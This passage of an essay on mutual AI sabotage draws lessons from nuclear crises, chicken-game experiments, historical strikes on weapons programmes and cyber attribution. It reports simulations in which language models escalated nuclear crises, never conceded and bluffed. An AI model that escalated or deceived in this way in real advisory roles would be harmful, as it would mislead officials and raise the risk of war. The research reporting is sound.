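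Crises that never happened pose the same problem. If a weak state expects to lose, it may give in quietly or avoid the dispute, and its rival's victory will not appear in any data set. Beardsley adds that ambitious states, and states with dangerous neighbours, are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Their record may reflect the disputes they get into more than the weapons they have.

*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) separates two kinds of crisis. When both states could have stayed out, those that remain are probably well matched, so their arsenals don't predict the winner, and the result depends on how they signal during the crisis. When the threat comes as a surprise, the target had no chance to stay out, and a large nuclear advantage should help the side making the threat. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30% of the time overall, a higher rate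 than Sechser and Fuhrmann's, though most attempts still fail. Their *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) keeps the same distinction.

A long AI race would resemble the first kind of crisis, because each government could assess its rival's strength for years before confronting it. The sudden discovery of a secret project would resemble the second. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory also suggests that sabotage might coerce better than a nuclear threat. A cyberattack cannot seize a rival's AI system but might ruin it, and the attacker would suffer far less harm than after a nuclear strike if the rival's retaliation stays limited.

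### Luck

None of the 20 crises in Kroenig's study led to nuclear war, but 20 crises are too few to show that the risk was low. If each crisis had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, there would have been a 36% chance that all 20 ended without one. Even with a risk of nearly 14% per crisis, that chance would have been 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because the crises were not equally dangerous.

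In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both worked hard to avoid war from about 25 October, yet the most dangerous incidents happened after that. Their caution helped, especially Kennedy's refusal to bomb the battery that shot down an American U-2. But neither leader could influence the few tired officers on a Soviet submarine who had to decide whether to fire a nuclear torpedo.

### How an AI crisis could differ

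Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis because each commanded, however imperfectly, the forces involved. In the United States, private companies build the leading AI systems, and a president might need their help to understand a rival's demand and comply with it. A dispute could also involve the companies' foreign investors or the countries that host their data centres.

Missiles are easy to photograph. American pilots could watch crews dismantle the launch sites in Cuba, and American sailors could count the missiles on the decks of departing freighters. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not what its computers are doing or whether someone has copied the software to another site.

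The third difference is that the incentive to go first may be stronger in an AI crisis. In 1962 a surprise attack by the United States might have destroyed most Soviet long-range weapons, but Kennedy had a strong reason to wait because he could not be sure of destroying all of them, and even a few would have destroyed American cities. An attack on an AI project could be useful even if it only delayed the project for a year. If a rival's lead is growing, a government may think that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. In Bell and Macdonald's terms, an AI crisis could then combine an incentive to go first with weak control over what follows.

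Kennedy's blockade gave Khrushchev several days to think, and Kennedy could have lifted it at any time. Quiet sabotage gives the target no time to think, because the damage is done before anyone notices it. A public cut in a rival's supply of AI chips would be more like the blockade, since it is visible and reversible.

Finally, Kennedy had something to trade. The Jupiter missiles mattered to Khrushchev, at least as a symbol, and American submarines could do the missiles' job better. An equivalent in an AI crisis would have to be valuable to the rival but easy to give up. Relaxing export controls on chips might be valuable enough, but a government that feared its rival's AI would not find it easy.

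## How do people and AI models play chicken in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and repeat the same confrontation many times. They can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different president, or measure how much Kennedy feared a war. The drawback of experiments is that the players don't risk their lives, as they would in a real crash or war.

### Chicken in the laboratory

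The first section's formula predicts that players will stand firm less often when a crash is worse. The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested this in 1966 by having pairs of people play chicken many times, in versions with milder and harsher crashes. People yielded more often when the crash was harsher. But a player who will meet the same opponent again can accept a crash now to teach the opponent to yield later, and has less reason to do so when the crash is harsher. A government in a dispute over superintelligence may not get a second round, so it may not have this reason to accept a crash.

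Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss gave their players threats they could carry out. Each player ran an imaginary trucking company and earned more the faster a truck reached its destination. Part of the shortest road was wide enough for only one truck, so if the two met there, one had to back up. Players could avoid the problem by taking a longer road, but they earned less. In some versions, one or both players had a gate that could close the short road to the other's truck.

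The gates made things worse. *The Face of Bargaining*, a 1961 paper from this line of research, reports that players found it hardest to agree when both could threaten each other, and somewhat easier when only one could threaten the other. They earned as much as possible only when neither could make threats.

Closing a gate is more like sabotage than a head-on collision, because it stops the rival from reaching its goal. Supporters of MAIM expect two states that can block each other to hold back, but the trucking players used their gates and lost money. The comparison is loose, since the players risked only pennies and had no reason to fear a war. But it suggests that people who have a low-risk way to block a rival will often use it.

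Deutsch and Krauss also tested whether talking would help by repeating the experiment with headphones that let the players speak to each other, according to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023). The players earned about as much as before, and those who talked more did no better. A hotline between two governments may similarly achieve little unless the people using it have something to offer.

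### War games

War games use more experienced players and more detailed situations. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game in which hundreds of players, in teams, led a fictional nuclear state. The researchers varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable.

Teams that trusted their hacking tools were more dangerous than teams that knew their own system was vulnerable, because their confidence made them more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but they were tempted to let local commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, a version of the automated retaliation described earlier. In an AI crisis, a government confident that it can disable a rival's project with a cyberattack may likewise be more dangerous than one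 that fears for its own.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players lead governments and AI companies, comes closer to the AI rivalry. In 2025, its facilitators reported that races destabilised the simulated world, that the international agreements players reached were hard to make robust, and that cybersecurity often seemed to matter a great deal. These are impressions from sessions that had no comparison group.

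### An AI race with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Each volunteer represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

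| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In the notation of the first section, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, an order game theorists call a deadlock. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing unsafe whatever the rival does. But both players also prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safety, so a single round contains no dilemma.

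A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But at the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from that race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

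This changes the game if the whole race counts as one decision. The next table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | T (unsafe against safe) | R (both safe) | P (both unsafe) | S (safe against unsafe) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma |
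| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma |

No level of risk turns this race into chicken, because chicken requires that unsafe play be tempting against a safe rival and that safe play be the best response to an unsafe one. The first condition holds only if the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and the second only if it is above 92%. The gap is so wide because a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival loses the race and earns almost nothing.

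From the second round on, volunteers chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it wasn't. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to influence how often they chose unsafe, but found no sign of that.

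They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that volunteers copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had made one in the previous round.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest analyses, players who were ahead chose unsafe less often, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the other, it was not significant (p = 0.113). The pattern applied only when both players had just chosen safe. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

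The copying matters more for policy, because if people match what they see a rival do, both caution and carelessness could spread. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the winner, but a state that lost a real AI race could also suffer if the winner lost control of its system.

### Language models in a single round

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI, 379 of which were games of chicken. The researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, to write the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and to filter out poor ones. Each tested model played both sides, as two copies that could not see each other's choice.

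The score is the share of games in which the two copies reached the highest combined payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% |

Several AI models that nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma became cautious in chicken, as the theory predicts. This matches Rapoport and Chammah's finding that people yield more when the crash is worse.

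The 77% may overstate how often both sides held back, because it could include games in which one copy gave way to the other. The score adds the two payoffs together, and in chicken that total is often the same whether one side yields or both do. In the first section's example, 1 and −1 add up to the same total as 0 and 0.

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the results in six of the models by adding text to the scenarios that described either a binding contract between the players or an exchange of messages before the game. Both additions raised the average score across all the types of game. In chicken, however, mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight.

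Both copies received the same reassurance and acted on it. Reassurance that would help in a trust dilemma encourages players in a game of chicken to press on. Two governments that reassure each other without first working out which game they are in could make a crash more likely.

Across the whole set of games, the best addition was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side. This works much like the coin toss in the first section, which settles who yields without a crash.

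When Cobben and colleagues stated the payoffs as numbers alongside the story, the models' average score in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. Models also did slightly worse against a different model than against a copy of themselves.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

A real crisis involves a series of threats and replies, which a game with a single choice leaves out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear-armed states through simulated crises of up to 40 turns. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

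The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action, and then secretly chose its actual one from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time and could see the full record of earlier turns.

Payne also added accidents. Each time a model took a step at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

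#### Deadlines

Nine games had no stated deadline. In the other twelve, the scenario set a time limit, though half of those games ended well before it. Excluding games that models played against themselves, the models' records differed greatly between the two conditions.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
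| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, and its rivals learned to take advantage of this. With a deadline approaching, its typical highest move rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 125 is nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Its earlier restraint had misled its opponents. In one game Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's past bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat, and it lost.

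The deadline may not be the whole cause. Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about regime survival and one about fear of a first strike, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Still, an AI race could create a similar deadline. If a government believed that its rival would start an intelligence recursion next month, and that defeat would then be permanent, it would be in much the same position as GPT-5.2 on its last turn, and its past patience would be a poor guide to what it would do.

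#### Threats and concessions

Threats seldom worked. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after 18% of moves at or above the level of battlefield nuclear weapons. More often, they escalated in return.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and the models also never chose any of these. Their mildest move was to return to their starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

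The rules of Payne's simulation offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded would therefore usually have lost territory. In two games, a nuclear strike at the deadline won the game for the attacker, and the simulation recorded mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Standing firm against a rival who also stood firm, which causes a crash in chicken, was often the way to win.

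#### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

Payne reports that battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games. That figure probably overstates their use, because it covers every move at 450 or above on his scale, including the "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850, which is not an attack. Claude described choosing that move as "staying below actual nuclear use".

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in games played by GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into a full nuclear exchange. Schelling described this danger of accidental escalation, and the Soviet submarine illustrated it in 1962, although Payne set the odds of an accident in the simulation himself.

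#### Credibility and madness

Payne concludes that conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible, but the evidence for this is thin. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome depended on what each side had credibly committed itself to doing, although chance could explain part of the difference because each pairing played only one game.

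Claude had a different credibility problem. At low levels of escalation it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle and high levels it usually went further than it had announced. This helped it surprise its opponents but not deter them, because an unannounced threat cannot make a rival back down.

Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. It called its "reputation for unpredictability" a tool and did what it announced only half the time. The idea came partly from Payne's briefing, which described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable and given to bravado. Gemini made some of these remarks while playing that leader, but Payne points out that every model played both states and kept its own style in each. The strategy was unsuccessful, as Gemini won four of its twelve games against the other models, the fewest of the three.

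### Who can stand in for a leader?

The same models behaved very differently in the two tests. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both scored 91% in Cobben and colleagues' chicken scenarios. In Payne's simulation, however, Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 escalated steeply when it faced deadlines. A model that looks cautious in one game may not be cautious in another.

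Human experts seem to be more careful than language models. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, changed their behaviour when the researchers described the scenario differently, and did not adjust to different kinds of opponent. Payne used newer models, but if the gap remains, his simulation probably makes nuclear crises look more violent than they would be with people in charge.

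Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in 1962, but none of Payne's models ever did. Payne thinks models may lack the fear that restrained the two leaders. He also says nuclear peace since 1945 may owe a lot to luck, in which case the historical record makes leaders look more restrained than they are.

The volunteers in the AI race experiment also differ from national leaders. They had an average age of 28, could earn a bonus of at most £5, and decided alone, while a government is a group of people who may disagree about who should bear the losses from backing down. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1996) proposes a version of the game in which two teams play chicken against each other while the members of each team also play it among themselves. An AI rivalry has the same two levels, since rival companies and ministries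 within one country may each wait for another to slow down first.

Laboratory results are most useful when the behavior being studied does not depend on the size of the stakes. People playing for a few pounds copied a rival's carelessness, and leaders with far more to lose might do the same. Experiments are least useful for estimating how often a crisis would end in disaster, because that depends on how much the players fear disaster, and no experimenter can reproduce the fear of nuclear war.

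Payne acknowledges that the models he tested will soon be out of date, and companies withdrew two of the models in Cobben and colleagues' study before the researchers could repeat their tests. Both studies are still more direct as evidence about AI systems themselves. Payne expects these systems to be used increasingly in military decisions, perhaps to judge how far a crisis has escalated. Officials who consult one may get different advice depending on whether they mention a deadline or write out the payoffs as numbers.

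## Has sabotage stopped weapons programmes before?

Supporters of MAIM can point to a long history of attacks on nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. They add that even Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Because the targets had no nuclear weapons, none of those attacks set one nuclear power against another, as sabotage between the United States and China would.

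### Norwegian heavy water, 1942–1944

German scientists in the Second World War planned to build reactors with heavy water, a rare form of water that helps keep a nuclear chain reaction going. They got it from the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies attacked to deny Germany a bomb. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment in February 1943, but the Germans soon repaired it. That November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann. In 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the heavy water that Germany was trying to move out of Norway.

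The Allies had to keep attacking because each success was temporary. How much the attacks delayed a German bomb is uncertain, since Germany never ran a bomb project on anything like the American scale. The Allies also had little to fear from provoking a country they were already fighting, whereas a state that sabotaged an AI project in peacetime would risk starting a war.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel wanted to stop Iraq from using Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France, to make plutonium for a bomb. In 1979, Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French factory, and in 1980 Iran bombed the site to little effect. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor began operating, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

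The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's bomb by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of its possible yearly output ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to Israel's 8, with the Iraqis estimating 2 and the French 4. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would almost certainly have noticed, and France could then have cut off the fuel.

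The bombing may also have made Iraq more determined. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

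In what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett maintains that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder to produce. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

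Reiter thought Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979. His source was the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems safer. If she is right, Israel delayed a possible Iraqi attempt to build a bomb but then provoked Iraq into actually trying.

Israel and Iraq did not go to war over the raid, perhaps because Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections and sanctions that followed eventually stopped the Iraqi programme. Even in 1991, American bombers missed some facilities because Washington did not know they existed. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* connects the raid to what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

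### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. No public evidence shows that it started another reactor.

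Israel's raid on Syria's reactor is probably the clearest success, and Syria's weakness explains much of it. Syria had one facility worth bombing and needed foreign help to replace it. Israel also kept officially silent about the raid for more than ten years, so Syrian leaders never had to admit that they had lost a reactor. Israel still risked retaliation. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, lists all-out war among the risks of such strikes, particularly between countries that share a border, as Israel and Syria do.

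### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was malicious software that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed the speed at which they spun while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so that the failures looked like bad engineering. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. Its apparent aim was to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a war.

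Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. It is hard to tell how long the sabotage delayed the programme because Iranian centrifuges also broke down on their own, and sabotage that passes for an accident is hard to measure as well as to detect. Iran built up its own hacking forces in the following years. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacking the websites of American banks, but no war followed.

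Stuxnet is the closest precedent for secretly spoiling a rival's training run. It delayed Iran without deterring it.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the US strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's main facilities, but Michigan Public (2025) quoted Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as saying that Iran could have a few cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) running again within months.

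Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, so the strikes added roughly half a year. These estimates assume Iran has decided to build a bomb, so they don't measure how likely that decision is.

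Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The stockpile probably survived, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, but Iran has since kept them away from the bombed facilities, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

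The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from building a bomb. This second war did far more harm than the first. Iran severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused an energy crisis. Yet after two months of war, the United States still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, and some analysts thought that few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely.

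The unchanged estimate might also mean that Iran had recovered little since June 2025. Iranian officials had said the damage had stopped them from enriching uranium. But without inspections, outsiders have less evidence to judge whether Iran has recovered.

The two sides agreed a truce in April but were exchanging attacks again by July. American intelligence analysts then expected the strikes to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. This is evidence against the hope that threatening sabotage would help states obtain inspections.

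### Strikes that major powers rejected

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider force. His officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons on China's nuclear facilities, or sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy them. Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the military consequences that officials feared. The United States also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action in 1963, without success. Some American officials doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

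In 1969, after deadly clashes on their border, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. This is the nearest historical parallel to an American or Chinese attack on the other's AI projects, because the Soviet Union and China both already had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders left no clear public explanation for holding back, but they had reasons to hesitate. The United States gave them no encouragement, an attack might have missed some of China's bombs, and it could have started a long war with an enormous neighbour. China also agreed to border talks that autumn, which reduced the pressure to act. The threat of attack may have helped bring about those talks.

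Weaker states have deterred attacks too. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan had considered hitting India's nuclear installations. In 1994 the United States held back from bombing North Korea, whose conventional forces could have devastated South Korea.

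These decisions suggest that a government can be badly frightened by a rival's project and still decide that an attack would be worse. They do not prove that the United States and China would show the same restraint, because a rival's AI could seem more dangerous than a small nuclear arsenal.

### What the systematic studies found

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, collects every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so, and tests which conditions made such cases more likely. They were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict or conflicting foreign policy interests, and when the target was highly autocratic. FORRT's entry on the paper in a database of replications records that another team reanalysed the original data and got the same estimate for violent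 conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters states from attacking. This seems to conflict with the American decisions on China and North Korea. But their data include strikes that governments considered and then dropped, so the overall pattern could easily hide the reasons for dropping them. Fear of retaliation may strongly discourage officials from carrying out an attack without doing much to stop them from planning one.

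The same two researchers later studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the operation failed or the attacker did not know where the important targets were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify under international law.

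This finding is a problem for MAIM, because a project that reached the red line of an intelligence recursion would already be far advanced. A rival that wanted a lasting delay would do better to strike earlier, when it would have much less evidence of danger to justify an attack.

Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar conclusion by comparing cases in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief. She suggests that a state with little nuclear technology may give up after an attack because rebuilding is too expensive, as Syria appears to have done. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more invested in continuing, so an attack may speed up its programme. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to establish it.

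In AI, the United States and China are both at the advanced end of her scale. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility to destroy, whereas several American companies build frontier AI at many sites. Outside the world wars, attackers were usually stronger than their targets, although Iran and Iraq were near equals when they bombed each other's reactors during their war. Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic. A Chinese attack on an American AI project would differ from past attacks in almost all these respects.

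The record of past attacks can also understate how well sabotage works, because researchers can count only the attacks they know about, and the most successful covert sabotage may still look like a series of accidents.

### How quickly could a state rebuild?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long it takes to build an AI data centre, or to reach a given level of AI capability, among its open research questions. The AI rows below are therefore reasoned comparisons, not measurements.

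| What the attacker destroys | What the target needs to replace it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor | A willing foreign supplier | Iraq and Syria never replaced theirs |
| Enrichment plant | Centrifuges, skilled staff and a safe site | Months for a few cascades, longer for a full plant |
| Data centre | Electricity, cooling, buildings and advanced chips | Depends mostly on the supply of chips and power |
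| Trained AI model | A surviving copy, or another training run | Very short with a copy, otherwise perhaps months |
| Research team | People with the same skills and knowledge | Possibly years, unless other teams know the methods |

Data centres, like enrichment plants, are large, expensive and full of specialised machines. The chips may be harder to replace than centrifuges, especially for a country that cannot make the best ones itself. But a data centre is easier to do without, because other data centres can take over its work. Suppose a project needs six more months of computing, shared equally among five sites. If sabotage closes one site, the other four can finish in 7.5 months, provided the work divides evenly. If it closes four, the last site would need 30 months. A government could shorten the delay by taking chips from commercial customers.

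Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied and stored in several places, so an attacker would have to find and corrupt every copy. Even then, the researchers would still know how they trained it and could do so again without repeating all the experiments that led to it. Grossi made the same point about Iran after the 2025 strikes, saying that "the knowledge is there". Killing the researchers would do more lasting damage, but it would be much harder to pass off as an accident and more likely to bring retaliation.

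Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably easy to observe and sabotage now because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

Even a short delay could matter more in AI than in the nuclear cases. Iran's programme posed the same threat to Israel six months later, but if American and Chinese AI projects are only months apart, a six-month setback could put the saboteur in the lead. The victim would then have the same reason to sabotage the new leader.

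## Do cyberattacks deter?

MAIM relies on hacking more than on any other weapon. But many researchers who study cyber conflict doubt that hacking works well as a threat, even though governments hack one another constantly.

A state that can't trace a cyberattack on its AI project will find it harder to retaliate, which helps the saboteur. But the threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent if cyberattacks often fail or the target can't judge whether they would work.

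### Who did it?

Strategists call the difficulty of identifying a hacker the attribution problem. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give it as one reason MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country under missile attack knows whom to strike back at, but advanced AI could help hackers hide their identity by imitating another country's coding style.

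Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation. The political scientist Joseph Nye had already made a compatible argument in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He held that attribution problems mainly affect deterrence by punishment, because a state has to know whom to punish, and that they do not hinder deterrence by denial, by norms or by entanglement, where an attacker holds back because its own economy would suffer too.

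Attribution is probably easier for an attack on a leading AI project than for everyday hacking. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that hackers are more likely to be exposed when they attack valuable targets (explained in Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2020, *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition*). Such targets are complex, so intruders are more likely to leave clues, and a serious attack is more likely to prompt a major investigation.

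Proving to others who carried out a cyberattack can expose intelligence sources. After the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, many people were sceptical until a press leak revealed that American spies had access to North Korean networks. Arab News' *Preventing ‘cyber Pearl Harbor’* points out that the leak also exposed a sensitive source of intelligence. A government might therefore know who sabotaged its AI project and still be unwilling to publish the evidence.

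Uncertainty about who launched a cyberattack can also encourage other states to attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models several states that can attack one defender, who sees only an unreliable clue about which of them did it. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect, and the others can attack with less fear of blame. Sandeep Baliga, one of the model's creators, says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* that if Americans expect Russia to attack, China or even France can hack them and "we would think it's likely Russia".

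Suppose someone has sabotaged an American AI project, only China or Russia could have done it, and the evidence points to the real culprit 80% of the time. If the two were equally likely suspects beforehand and the evidence points to Russia, there is an 80% chance that Russia did it. If China was three times as likely as Russia beforehand, the same evidence leaves only a 57% chance that Russia did it. A government that wanted to be 70% sure before retaliating would retaliate in the first case but not in the second. MAIM would make China an obvious suspect, which could make sabotage safer for Russia.

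Even after identifying an intruder, a government may not know what the intruder was trying to do. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyber operations have several stages and can serve several purposes, which makes it hard to judge how much blame an attacker deserves. Hackers inside an AI company's network might be stealing a model, watching for an intelligence recursion or preparing to ruin a training run. The company's government might have to decide how to respond before it knew which.

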